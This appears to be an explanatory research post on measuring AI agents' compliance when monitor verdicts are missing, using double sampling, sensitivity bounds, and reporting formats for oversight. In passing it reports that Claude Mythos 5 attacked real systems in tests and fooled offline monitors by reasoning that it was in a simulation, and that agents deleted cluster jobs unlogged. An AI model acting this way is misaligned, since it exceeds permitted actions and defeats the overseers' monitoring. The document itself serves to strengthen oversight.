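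The paper tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations, all with human satisfaction ratings from 1 to 5. Language models simulating customers determined which ratings would be missing. Using the AI measurements reduced the mean width of the bounds on the average rating by 89%, from 2.05 points to 0.23. The midpoints of the bounds were off by 0.06 points on average, less than the estimates from any other method tested, including a Heckman model. The comparison put the Heckman model at a disadvantage because it used the AI measurement to predict who responded, without a separate factor such as workload.

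The condition held fairly well in this test. Among conversations with the same true rating, the chance of a response varied by less than 4.5 percentage points with the AI measurement. But simulated customers decided whether to respond, so the result is limited evidence about real customers and even weaker evidence about people who review agents.

The condition could easily fail in agent logs, because a violation too ambiguous for a reviewer may also be too ambiguous for the AI reader. If the reader catches 80% of reviewed violations but only 40% of unreviewed ones, its 90 flags correspond to 205 violations among the unreviewed actions, not 101, and compliance is 97.0%. Confusing records may also cause more false alarms, which would make the compliance estimate too low.

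The condition fails when the measurement determines which actions people review. A company whose staff check whatever the monitor flags can't use those flags as a shadow variable. It needs a measurement that wasn't used to choose actions for review, and should treat the monitor's flags as a recorded feature.

In the customer-service test, asking a model narrow factual questions from an auditor's point of view, such as whether the customer's problem was resolved, looked more credible than asking it to imitate the customer. For agents, the equivalent would be to ask whether a command deleted files outside the project folder, rather than whether a reviewer would have objected.

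An analyst can also relax the condition, as the paper does, by letting the odds of a missing verdict vary with the measurement, up to a chosen factor, among actions with the same true status. With a factor of 2, compliance at the hypothetical company is between 97.7% and 98.3%. The case in which recall falls to 40% requires a factor of 3 and lies outside that range. With this approach, the analyst makes an assumption about how differently the AI reader performs on the unreviewed actions, which may be easier to judge than how risky those actions are.

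Asking an AI model to fill in the missing verdicts is a weaker approach. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) had six models supply more than 5 million missing survey answers. The best setup was at most competitive with standard statistical methods. In the main comparison, where an answer's chance of being missing depended on the answer itself, the setup's 95% confidence intervals contained the right value only about 89% of the time, no better than dropping the missing answers.

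### How wrong the verdicts would have to be

The same reasoning applies to verdicts that exist but may be wrong. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether people stop talking to an AI model after it refuses a request. An AI judge labelled which replies were refusals. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and conversation log that he could measure precisely, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message.

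Kireyev then calculated how much mislabelling would erase each result. Let m be the share of users who continued after a labelled refusal and μ the estimated share who would have continued without one. In the worst case, some labelled refusals were really answers, and none of those users continued. The effect then disappears if the mislabelled share reaches

1 − m/μ.

For one version of GPT-4 Turbo, this share was 49%, whereas a second AI judge disagreed with only 6.4% of the refusal labels. Across the seven results, the threshold ranged from 24% to 51% and was always at least twice the observed disagreement.

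The results were less robust to the opposite error, in which the judge labelled refusals as answers. In three of the seven cases, the mislabelling needed to overturn the result was only 1.2 to 1.5 times the observed disagreement. Kireyev therefore repeated the analysis with the second judge's labels. All seven effects kept their direction, but one was no longer statistically significant.

He also tested the formula on two of the results by changing labels and rerunning the full analysis. Both effects disappeared at lower rates of mislabelling than the formula predicted, one of them at 17.6% instead of 31.5%. That rate was still almost four times the observed disagreement, but the test shows that a simple tipping-point formula can make a result look more secure than it is when the full analysis is complicated.

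Disagreement between judges is an imperfect benchmark because it misses mistakes that both judges can make, such as treating a polite partial refusal as an answer. Even so, Kireyev gives readers a threshold and something to compare it with. A company could do the same by publishing its tipping point of 12 next to the ratio of 5.2 between hard cases and all reviewed cases.

### Convenient ranges

One objection is that analysts can choose whichever range suits them. Using correct calculations, a company that considers ratios from 1 to 10 can report that compliance stays above 98%, while a critic who considers ratios up to 30 can report that it might not.

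Fixing the range before anyone sees the verdicts removes much of this freedom. *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial* (2021), which covers a trial of speech therapies, requires the researchers to call their results equivocal if plausible assumptions about missing data would overturn them. An audit plan could contain the same rule, but it would also need to state which ratios count as plausible, or the company could decide that after seeing the verdicts.

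Planning an analysis in advance doesn't remove all discretion. Mason and colleagues included their sensitivity analysis in the trial's plan and agreed on principles for judging the experts' answers. But they acknowledge that, against their own advice, they settled the detailed criteria only after reading those answers. An auditor can reduce the effect of this discretion by publishing the tipping point and the compliance rate at many ratios, so that readers who reject the chosen range can apply their own.

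### Ranges that go out of date

A range based on last year's reviews may be wrong this year, even if the auditor chose it honestly. Suppose a past follow-up supports a ratio of 5, which implies about 48 violations among the company's 1,000 unreviewed actions. The company then retrains its agents using the violations that reviewers found. Violations among reviewed actions fall from 90 to 45, while those among unreviewed actions stay at 48, so the ratio rises to 10. An analyst who still uses 5 will estimate about 70 total violations instead of the actual 93.

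People can cause the same shift. If staff learn that reviewers check shell commands closely, they may have agents do the same work through scripts that get less attention. They may do this just to avoid delays, without intending to evade review.

The mix of work can change too. In Kireyev's data, the refusal rate of one unchanged version of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. A judge's refusals could triple in the same way if agents started handling more security work. Kireyev recommends repeating his measurements periodically, for example every quarter. An auditor should also widen the range whenever the company retrains its agents on reviewed actions or changes which actions it reviews, until new evidence supports a narrower one.

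## Going back to the unreviewed actions

A company can replace an assumed odds ratio with a measured one by reviewing some of the actions that have no verdict. A fairly small sample is enough if the company draws it at random and reviewers reach a verdict on nearly every action in it.

### Double sampling

Statisticians call this double sampling, and it dates from a 1946 article by Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz about postal surveys. A surveyor mails out questionnaires, draws a random sample of the people who didn't answer, contacts them by a more expensive method such as an interview, and combines the two sets of answers. In the excerpt reprinted as *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 2004), they recommend the method for reducing chance error and especially bias.

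*A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a postal survey of nurses in two states. About 53,000 replied, but the response rates were only 27% and 39%, which implies that roughly 115,000 did not. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,300 nonrespondents, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from more than 90%. Each nurse in the second sample represented almost 90 nonrespondents.

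The hypothetical company has 9,000 verdicts, including 90 violations, and 1,000 unreviewed actions. Suppose it draws 200 of the unreviewed actions at random. Its reviewers reach a verdict on all 200 and find 24 violations, a rate of 12%. At that rate, the 1,000 would contain about 120 violations. Adding the 90 already known gives about 210 out of 10,000, a violation rate of about 2.1%.

As before, c is coverage and v is the violation rate among the actions reviewed first. Let s be the rate in the follow-up sample, n the size of that sample and M the number of unreviewed actions it came from. Then

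estimated violation rate = c × v + (1 − c) × s,

standard error = (1 − c) × √((1 − n/M) × s × (1 − s) / n).

The term 1 − n/M reduces the standard error as the sample covers more of the unreviewed actions, and the error reaches zero when reviewers have judged them all. Here the standard error is 0.1 × √(0.8 × 0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or 0.21 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.5%. The corresponding interval for compliance is 97.5% to 98.3%, whereas the worst-case bounds were 89.1% and 99.1%.

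This interval assumes that the original 9,000 verdicts are complete and correct. If the first reviewers marked some violations as compliant, the company also needs to recheck a random sample of the actions they judged, as in the corrections for monitor error.

Just 200 extra verdicts greatly improve the estimate of the company's violation rate. If 12% of the unreviewed actions are violations, the original 9,000 verdicts estimate that rate only as well as a random sample of about 170 actions would. With the follow-up, the estimate is about as precise as one from a random sample of 3,300.

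The follow-up also estimates the odds ratio at 13.5, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 19. The estimate is just above the tipping point of about 12 for a customer who requires 98% compliance. But some values in the interval would meet that requirement, so the company would have to review more of the remaining 800 actions to determine whether it passes.

As with checks on the actions a monitor passes, the 200 actions have to be drawn at random, because reviewers who choose their own cases can bias the estimate. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel discuss a similar problem in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*. Small businesses in effect opt in to official surveys, and it is debatable whether those that answer still form a probability sample, in which every member of the population had a known chance of selection. With a random sample of nonrespondents, the statistician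 can again calculate a sampling error.

The kind of extra effort needed depends on why the verdict is missing. A judge that timed out may need only a longer time limit. If it's unclear whether a user agreed to a deletion, a reviewer can ask the user.

Closer study can also change how an action is judged. In July, Anthropic described its models' attacks on real systems during cybersecurity tests as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept referring to the internet as a simulation. Its staff later reran the models from points in the saved transcripts, changing the evidence about whether the internet was real. When they made it clearer that it was, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness.

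If the second reviewers are stricter than the first, though, part of the gap between 1% and 12% comes from the reviewers rather than the agents. The company can check for this by mixing some already reviewed actions into the batch without telling the reviewers which ones they are.

### Dividing the reviews between strata

The company can get more out of 200 reviews by dividing them unequally. Suppose 600 of the unreviewed actions are timeouts, of which 2% are violations, and 400 are abstentions, of which 27% are. That makes 120 violations in total, as before. A rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 sets the number of reviews in each stratum in proportion to

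(unreviewed actions in the stratum) × √(violation rate × (1 − violation rate)).

The result is 84 for the timeouts and 178 for the abstentions, so about a third of the reviews should go to the timeouts.

| How the company picks 200 actions | Timeouts | Abstentions | Standard error of the number of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | About 120 | About 80 | 20.6 |
| In proportion to the size of each stratum | 120 | 80 | 19.0 |
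| By Neyman's rule | 64 | 136 | 15.9 |

With Neyman's rule, 200 reviews are about as informative as 300 drawn from the whole group. If one stratum costs more to review, the company should also divide each stratum's number by the square root of its cost per review. If an abstention costs four times as much to review as a timeout, the best split is almost even.

The company won't know the violation rates in advance, but it can estimate them from a first batch or an earlier follow-up. A poor guess makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every stratum gets some reviews and the analyst scales up each stratum separately.

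Hansen and Hurwitz also considered how to divide a budget between the first round and the follow-up. If the 10,000 actions are themselves a sample from a much larger log, the best share of unreviewed actions to follow up is

√(B / (A × r)),

where r is the cost of a follow-up relative to a first review, B is the variance among the unreviewed actions (0.12 × 0.88, or 0.106) and A is the variance among all actions minus (1 − c) × B, which is about 0.010. If a follow-up costs 20 times as much as a first review, the company should follow up 73% of the unreviewed actions. If it costs 100 times as much, the share is 32%. Following up only 20%, as in the example, is the best choice at a cost ratio of about 260, which is possible when the first reviewer is an AI monitor and the second is a human expert. A company with cheaper follow-ups would get a more precise compliance rate by doing fewer first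 reviews and more follow-ups, though it might then catch fewer violations in time to stop them.

### When the sample contains no violations

When reviewers find no violations in a random sample of n actions, the usual standard error is misleading, but the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the violation rate at about 3/n.

The rule gives the highest violation rate at which a clean sample would not be surprising. If the rate is p, the chance that n actions include no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

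For 200 clean reviews, the limit is 1.5%, or 15 violations among the 1,000 unreviewed actions. The rule assumes a very large log, but the 200 reviews cover a fifth of these actions, so the exact limit is lower, at 13 violations. With the 90 known violations included, compliance is at least 98.97%. To show that the violation rate in a large log is below 0.1%, a company needs about 3,000 clean reviews.

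The limit also assumes that reviewers recognize every violation they see. If they recognize only 60%, the limit rises from 1.5% to 2.5%. Even one action among the 200 that reviewers couldn't classify would raise the limit from 1.5% to about 2.4%, because that action could be a violation.

### Actions that experts can't decide

Some actions will stay undecided even after an expert studies them, often because the record lacks a fact that nobody can recover. Suppose the experts find 24 violations among the 200 actions and judge 160 compliant, but can't decide the other 16. The violation rate in the sample is then between 12%, if all 16 were compliant, and 20%, if all were violations. Over all 10,000 actions it is between 2.1% and 2.9%, or between about 1.7% and 3.4% after allowing for chance error.

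These are again worst-case bounds, but they are 0.8 percentage points apart instead of 10. That gap is the share of actions that went unreviewed the first time (0.1) multiplied by the share of the follow-up sample that stayed undecided (0.08).

Survey statisticians usually adjust for the last nonrespondents by assuming they are missing at random, as Thompson and colleagues do. Here that would mean dropping the 16 undecided actions and using 24 out of 184, for an overall violation rate of 2.2%. This assumption is harder to justify for agents, since two rounds of reviewers could not decide these actions, which may well be the most ambiguous. An auditor can give the 2.2% as an estimate but should publish the bounds with it. Drawing replacements for the undecided actions is worse, because it hides the same assumption and makes the sample look complete.

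### The biological classifier outage

Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers in its August 2026 Risk Report, and it could investigate the gap only by going back to raw records. Those records were of conversations between people and AI models, not agents' actions, but agent logs could lose their verdicts in the same way those records did.

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models to give feedback. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted these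 people, but Anthropic acknowledges that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags. Staff therefore had no list of suspicious exchanges to go back to, but Anthropic still had the transcripts. It used a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, to scan for harmful biological content in every message people had sent during the period.

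The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers out of a model. Staff read all of the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve legitimate research or a weapon.

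Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. By its reasoning, as summarized by ai.rud.is, serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. thezvi (2026) disputes the general argument in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that an attacker might be stuck on only one or two problems that a single conversation could solve.

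The length of the conversations matters less if the scan found all the dangerous ones, but the review can't establish that. Staff read transcripts that the scan had flagged, and neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is mentions a sample of those it hadn't flagged, so the result depends on the scan's recall. The scan covered what people typed, and if it didn't check the models' replies too, it could have missed an innocent-looking question that got a dangerous answer.

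The red-teaming transcripts are another weak point. Even though no misuse was found in 30 of them, the rule of three implies that up to about 35 of the 378 could contain it. A red-teaming job would also have been good cover for an attacker, since asking for dangerous information was part of the work.

A random sample of the unflagged exchanges would not depend on the scan's judgement, which matters because an AI reviewer can make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. When Anthropic tested newer offline monitors on its cybersecurity incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning persuaded them that it was in a simulation.

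However, as in Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents, a scan is better than a random sample for finding a few dangerous cases among millions, though it is worse for measuring how common a problem is. Anthropic could have combined the two methods by sampling heavily from unflagged exchanges that touched on biology. If there were 100,000 of these and reviewers found no harm in a sample of 3,000, Anthropic could estimate that at most about 100 were harmful.

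A small random sample could also have revealed the outage. thezvi suggests giving every output some chance of review, however harmless it seems. If one exchange in 100,000 had been sampled, reviewers would have received about four a day from the contractors' platforms. Anyone who checked whether the classifiers had run on them would have noticed the fault within days instead of after eleven months. Anthropic concluded from the outage that it is more likely to have other, similar problems it doesn't know about.

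### Random tax audits

Tax authorities mostly audit returns that look wrong, so they can't infer the compliance of all taxpayers from those audits. To measure it, they also audit some returns at random.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began doing this in 1964 with the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, which usually ran every three years. The IRS retired it after a 1988 study and created the National Research Program in 2000 (W. P. Carey School of Business, *Closing the gap*, 2007). For the new program's first study, the IRS divided individual returns for the 2001 tax year into strata and drew about 46,000 at random. Staff gathered the information that the IRS and third parties already had about each taxpayer, and trained examiners then decided whether the return needed an audit.

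The results feed into estimates of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2024 that the IRS estimated the gap at $428 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, after subtracting late payments and tax collected through enforcement.

Even random audits miss many violations. The IRS adjusts their results for violations its examiners missed, which raises the estimate of tax lost to individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. The GAO criticized the IRS for not analysing what lies behind the undetected part. If the hypothetical company's experts also detected only 52% of violations, the 24 they found would imply about 46 in the sample, and the overall violation rate would be 3.2% instead of 2.1%.

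The IRS audits so many large corporations that it estimates their tax gap without a random sample, using a calculation to compensate. A company that reviews most of its agents' actions would need a defensible model of how reviewers chose what to review before it could do the same.

The IRS has also been piloting AI to select returns for the research program. This doesn't have to undermine the estimates, as long as every return still has a known chance of selection and the analyst weights the results accordingly.

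### Keeping the records

A company can follow up on an unreviewed action only if it has kept the raw record. Anthropic could scan the contractors' conversations because it still had the transcripts, even though the flags were lost. It couldn't do the same for the agents that deleted jobs on its computing cluster, because they weren't logged. A useful record includes the user's instructions, the agent's tool calls and their results, and the permissions in force at the time.

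How long transcripts are kept also matters. If Anthropic had deleted the contractors' transcripts after 30 days and traffic had been steady, a scan in April 2026 would have covered about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges.

Missing records widen the range of possible compliance rates even when the follow-up goes well. Suppose the hypothetical company has deleted the records of 300 of its 1,000 unreviewed actions, and a sample from the other 700 has a 12% violation rate. The 700 then include about 84 violations, and the 300 without records could include anywhere from 0 to 300 more, so overall compliance is between 95.3% and 98.3%, before allowing for chance error.

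Customers may object that these records contain their code, messages and passwords. Anthropic is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests. According to ai.rud.is, customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing would lose that protection, and some heavily regulated ones will probably leave.

Double sampling can reduce the intrusion, because a company that draws its follow-up sample every week can delete the unsampled records after each draw. Customers could also review their own sampled records and share only the counts. Both arrangements still require keeping every record until the draw, so neither fully answers the objection. If a customer refuses to keep records even that long, the auditor should treat that customer's unreviewed actions as unknown and use worst-case bounds for them.

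The first US program of random tax audits was intrusive, and according to Laffie's *National Research Program*, it ended amid cost overruns and complaints from taxpayers. The IRS designed its replacement to be less burdensome by checking existing data first. GAO's *Tax Administration* records that the GAO had found the new program necessary and its design sound. The savings were smaller than the IRS had hoped. It accepted only 5.5% of the 46,007 returns as accurate without an audit and handled another 3.9% by post, while nearly 90% still led to face-to-face audits.

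A company can limit the expense of auditing its agents' actions by reviewing a random sample of the 1,000 that went unreviewed. At half an hour each, 200 reviews take 100 hours. Reviewers could instead spend those hours giving all 1,000 actions six minutes each, but they would probably be unable to decide many of them. Survey organizations often use double sampling to save money, since they only have to pursue a fraction of nonrespondents. *Subsampling for Non-response Follow-up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how the Canadian Social Survey limited its telephone follow-up to a random subsample in two rounds. The US General Social Survey also subsampled nonrespondents in 2004, and *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) explains that concentrating on fewer cases allows a more intensive effort on each.

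## What an oversight report should state

Even a careful follow-up leaves some actions without a verdict, so anyone who publishes a compliance rate has to decide how to count them. Accountants, health agencies and medical researchers have faced the same choice for decades, and many count an item they can't check as a failure.

### Counting what nobody could check

Accountants who audit a company often test a sample of its transactions, for example to see whether a manager approved each payment. The rules for such samples are in *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), an international standard as adapted by the FRC, the UK accounting regulator. If an auditor can't test a selected item, perhaps because the company has lost the documents, and no suitable alternative test exists, the auditor must treat the item as a deviation. A deviation is a case in which the company did not follow its own procedure.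 Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, uses the same wording.

In the follow-up where experts found 24 violations among 200 actions and couldn't decide 16, the auditing rule would count the undecided actions as deviations, for a total of 40 and a rate of 20%. Dropping the undecided actions would give a rate of 13%.

The standard allows some flexibility before an item counts as a deviation. If a customer doesn't reply when asked to confirm a debt, the auditor can look for a later payment instead. Similarly, if an agent's record doesn't show whether a deletion went through, a reviewer can check the file server. The auditor can also replace an item the test doesn't apply to, such as a voided check, but only after confirming that the company voided it properly. A reviewer might be able to replace a command that an agent drafted but never ran, but not an abstention, because the test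 applied and the reviewer couldn't complete it.

CMS, the agency that runs the US Medicare health insurance program, has a similar rule. According to its *Improper Payment Measurement in the Medicare Fee-for-Service (FFS) Program*, staff draw a stratified random sample of claims each year, usually about 37,500, and ask the doctors or suppliers for medical records. If no records arrive within 75 days (60 days from the 2026 report onward), the claim counts as an error. Staff still review late records received before the reporting deadline, and providers can appeal.

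CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) reports an improper payment rate of 6.55% for this part of Medicare and 6.12% for Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Insufficient documentation caused 77% of Medicaid's improper payments, or about 4.7 percentage points of its rate, and other problems caused the remaining 1.4 points. If every poorly documented payment was proper, the true rate was 1.4%. Because CMS publishes this breakdown, readers can work out the range of 1.4% to 6.12% themselves. CMS also warns that the rate does not measure fraud.

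Trials of stop-smoking treatments often follow the Russell Standard, which Robert West and colleagues proposed in 2005. If researchers can't reach someone at the end of the trial, they count that person as a smoker, unless the person has died or moved to an untraceable address. The reasoning is that people who have started smoking again are less likely to reply.

### Whether missing verdicts should count as violations

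Critics object that these rules can overstate failure, as the Medicaid figures suggest. The rules can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose 30% of people stop smoking in each group of a trial, so the treatment does nothing. Researchers lose touch with a random 10% of the treated group and a random 30% of the comparison group. If they count everyone they lost as a smoker, the success rates are 27% and 21%, and the treatment appears to help. Hedeker, Mermelstein and Demirtas proposed in 2007 that researchers instead assume an odds ratio between being missing and smoking, and vary it. An auditor can do much the same for missing verdicts.

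The same distortion could affect AI agents. Two agents might each comply 99% of the time, while the judge times out at random on 2% of one agent's actions and 8% of the other's. Counting timeouts as violations would then give compliance rates of 97.0% and 91.1%, a difference due entirely to the timeouts.

One argument for counting missing verdicts as violations is that it removes the incentive to leave hard cases unreviewed. If reviewers at the hypothetical company left 50 of the 90 known violations blank, the reviewed-only compliance rate would rise from 99.0% to 99.6%. With missing verdicts counted as violations, the rate would be 89.1% whether or not reviewers left those cases blank.

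But the rule gives reviewers a new incentive to mark doubtful actions as compliant. A reviewer who marks 500 of the 1,000 unreviewed actions as compliant without checking them raises the company's score by five percentage points. This is less of a problem in a financial audit, where the reviewer is independent of the company. A company that reviews its own agents would need an outsider to recheck a random sample of the actions marked compliant.

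The rule counts every unreviewed action as a violation, so it is better suited to deciding whether a company has proved its compliance than to estimating how its agents behaved. A customer could reasonably write it into a contract, but as a published estimate it would mislead readers about most companies.

### Deciding what to measure in advance

Clinical trial researchers can keep such questions apart by defining the quantity they want to estimate in the trial's protocol. The US National Research Council recommended this in its 2010 report *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials*. ICH E9(R1), a 2019 guideline that drug regulators in many countries use, calls this quantity the estimand. To define it, researchers specify the treatment, the population, the outcome, the summary statistic and how they will handle events that interrupt the treatment or change what the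 outcome means.

For AI agents, the equivalent choices are which agents and actions to include, which rules to check, whether to weight violations by severity, and how to count blocked actions. Suppose the company's monitor blocked 30 of the 90 known violations before they took effect. Counting all 90 measures how the agents behave, and gives a reviewed-only compliance rate of 99.0%. The rate rises to 99.3% if the report measures how often the agents succeeded in breaking a rule, because only 60 violations count.

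The guideline distinguishes such events from missing data. A blocked action can have a clear verdict, and the analyst only has to decide how to use it, whereas an action the judge never read has no verdict.

ICH E9(R1) also permits a composite outcome, in which an event such as stopping treatment is defined as a failure. The Medicare rate works similarly, since a payment counts as a failure if it was wrong or if nobody can document that it was right. Much of the criticism of CMS's rule no longer holds if readers understand that the rate measures documented compliance. An AI company could publish a similar rate, as long as it did not present the rate as the share of actions that followed the rules.

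Both documents recommend planning the sensitivity analysis before the results are in, and the National Research Council wanted the analysis to be mandatory in trial reports. An auditor of AI agents could set the range of odds ratios, the compliance threshold and the size of the follow-up sample before anyone sees the verdicts. The council put even more weight on preventing missing data, because no analysis can fully make up for it. For a company, that means fixing the causes of a judge's timeouts before deciding how to count them.

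### A format for the report

The format below combines the methods described in earlier sections and is not an existing standard. The entries are for the hypothetical company, which has a customer that requires 98% compliance.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | All 10,000 actions that the company's agents took in one month, with the log checked against the model provider's billing records |
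| What counts | Each action counts once, and blocked attempts count as violations |
| Count at each stage | 10,000 logged, 10,000 sent to a judge, 9,400 answered, 9,000 with a verdict |
| Reasons for missing verdicts | 600 timeouts and 400 abstentions |
| Reviewed-only compliance | 99.0% (90 violations in 9,000 verdicts) |
| Worst-case bounds | 89.1% to 99.1% |
| Corrected estimate | 98.5%, if verdicts are missing at random within each group in the next table |
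| Tipping point | Compliance falls below 98% if the odds of violation are more than 12 times as high among unreviewed actions as among reviewed ones |
| Follow-up sample | 200 of the 1,000 unreviewed actions, drawn at random; reviewers decided all of them and found 24 violations |
| Compliance after the follow-up | 97.9% (95% confidence interval 97.5% to 98.3%) |

The report should state the population first because every later figure depends on it. The auditing standard similarly requires evidence that the population behind a sample is complete. For AI agents, billing records are a useful check, since an agent missing from the company's log still uses a model that somebody pays for. If the bills show more use than the log, the company should publish the difference as an estimate of unlogged activity.

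An oversight report should state how many actions reach each stage, so readers can see where verdicts are lost. At this company, verdicts are lost only after an action reaches the judge, so monitoring more agents would not help. Anthropic published such counts for its search of 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity incidents, so readers can work out how many transcripts Claude never reviewed.

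An overall coverage of 90% can conceal poor coverage of the actions that matter most. The company should therefore break its figures down by the kind of action and by the stakes, such as whether anyone can undo the result:

| Group | Actions | Coverage | Reviewed-only compliance | Compliance after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits | 8,000 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Shell commands that staff can undo | 1,500 | 53% | 96.3% | 95.0% |
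| Shell commands that nobody can undo | 500 | 40% | 90.0% | 81.0% |

Reviewers originally found 40, 30 and 20 violations in the three groups. Weighting each group by coverage gives a total of about 146 violations, which yields the corrected estimate of 98.5%. The follow-up raises the total to about 210. Within the two groups of shell commands, the actions without a verdict were therefore riskier than those with one, although the correction assumed they were not.

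The last row of the table is the most important finding, and the overall rate hides it. The follow-up sample happened to include 60 irreversible commands, 15 of which were violations. At that rate, the 300 unreviewed irreversible commands include about 75 violations. Adding the 20 already known gives about 95 out of 500, or roughly one in five, at a company that could have advertised 99% compliance. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for compliance on irreversible commands is wide, from about 75% to 87%.

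The company could still summarize all this for a customer in one sentence, saying that about 97.9% of its agents' actions complied (95% confidence interval 97.5% to 98.3%), that this includes an estimate for the tenth of actions without an initial verdict, and that compliance was much lower for irreversible commands. The company has not shown that it meets the 98% requirement. Without a follow-up, the summary should give the worst-case bounds and the tipping point, since the corrected estimate alone would have suggested that the company passed.

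The entries assume that the original verdicts are right, so a report should also include a check of those verdicts. Suppose an outside expert rechecks a random sample of 300 of the 8,910 compliant verdicts and finds no mistakes. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the compliant verdicts could still be wrong. That is about 89 more violations, enough to lower compliance by another 0.9 percentage points.

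Most of the format takes little work. Software can produce the counts and the coverage figures, and the bounds take one line of arithmetic. Only the follow-up and the recheck need much of people's time. A company whose software can't produce the counts doesn't know which of its agents' actions anyone reviewed.

### Proposals for AI companies

GovAI makes five recommendations for companies that monitor their own agents' actions after they happen. The first is to report the share of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, which corresponds to coverage by group in the format above. Three concern tests with staged attacks, and the other is to report the delay between an attack and its detection.

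Any report on offline monitoring should include the delay. Two companies with the same coverage and compliance rate offer very different protection if one finds a violation within an hour and the other takes a month. But GovAI's five recommendations focus mainly on catching a dangerous agent, and a company could follow them all without revealing how often its agents break rules. They don't include reporting the reasons for missing verdicts or checking a random sample of what the monitors pass over.

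In Apollo Research's November 2026 proposal, monika_j and Hobbhahn want evaluators to test whether monitors run in every internal setting. This coverage claim, the first of six in the proposal, is false if even one setting is unmonitored, however little traffic it carries. This strictness is useful because the worst incident can happen in a neglected setting, as happened when agents deleted jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster.

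An evaluator should report both whether any setting is unmonitored and what share of actions in each setting receives a verdict. GovAI's percentage can't replace the claim that every setting is monitored, because a company could monitor 99.9% of its traffic and still leave one setting unmonitored. The claim can't replace the percentage either, because a company could have a monitor in every setting but, in some of them, have it read only one exchange in 500.

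METR's work shows how much the evaluator's access matters. For its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues had access only to the internal version of the report, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

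METR had much better access at OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which METR could read the company's code and the monitor's instructions and interview about a dozen staff. One main aim was to estimate the share of agents' activity that OpenAI monitored. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), the resulting estimate of 75% to 94% was for traffic *eligible* for monitoring, meaning OpenAI intended it to reach a monitor. The estimate left out agents on an internal research service whose size METR could not determine.

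METR estimated that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. But a fault probably kept around 10% of that eligible traffic from being monitored between May and July 2026, and the monitor returned an error on less than 0.2% of requests. If these figures apply to the same traffic, the monitor produced a result for only about 89% of it. A company that published only the 99.2% figure would have overstated its coverage by about ten percentage points.

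The 10% is very uncertain because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to calculate it. Logging counts at each stage would have provided that data and might have exposed the fault sooner. OpenAI staff found the problem before the exercise and fixed it during the three weeks. OpenAI has also changed the system since then, so none of these figures describes its current coverage.

### What the law requires

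None of the four main laws on the subject appears to require anyone to state what share of an agent's actions were reviewed. They mostly require companies to keep records, describe their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act comes closest for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must be able to log events automatically, and the companies that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months, which would be long enough for a follow-up sample. People must also be able to oversee the systems effectively, and developers must declare how accurate the systems are. But a company can meet all these duties without counting how many logged actions anyone reviewed. Also, an agent that writes code inside a company would often not be classified as high-risk.

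It is unclear how much detail European assessors will want. *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on a European Commission forum, argues that the Act's human oversight requirement implies a recorded decision for every consequential action an agent attempts. This is one contributor's interpretation, not official guidance, and the post promotes a software tool for this purpose. The contributor asks whether assessors expect records of each action, records of each session or only daily totals, and calls this the largest uncertainty among companies that use agents.

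In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, among other subjects. The office could ask for coverage figures in such a request even though the Act doesn't require companies to publish them. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the office is also looking for experts to advise it on evaluators who work inside AI companies.

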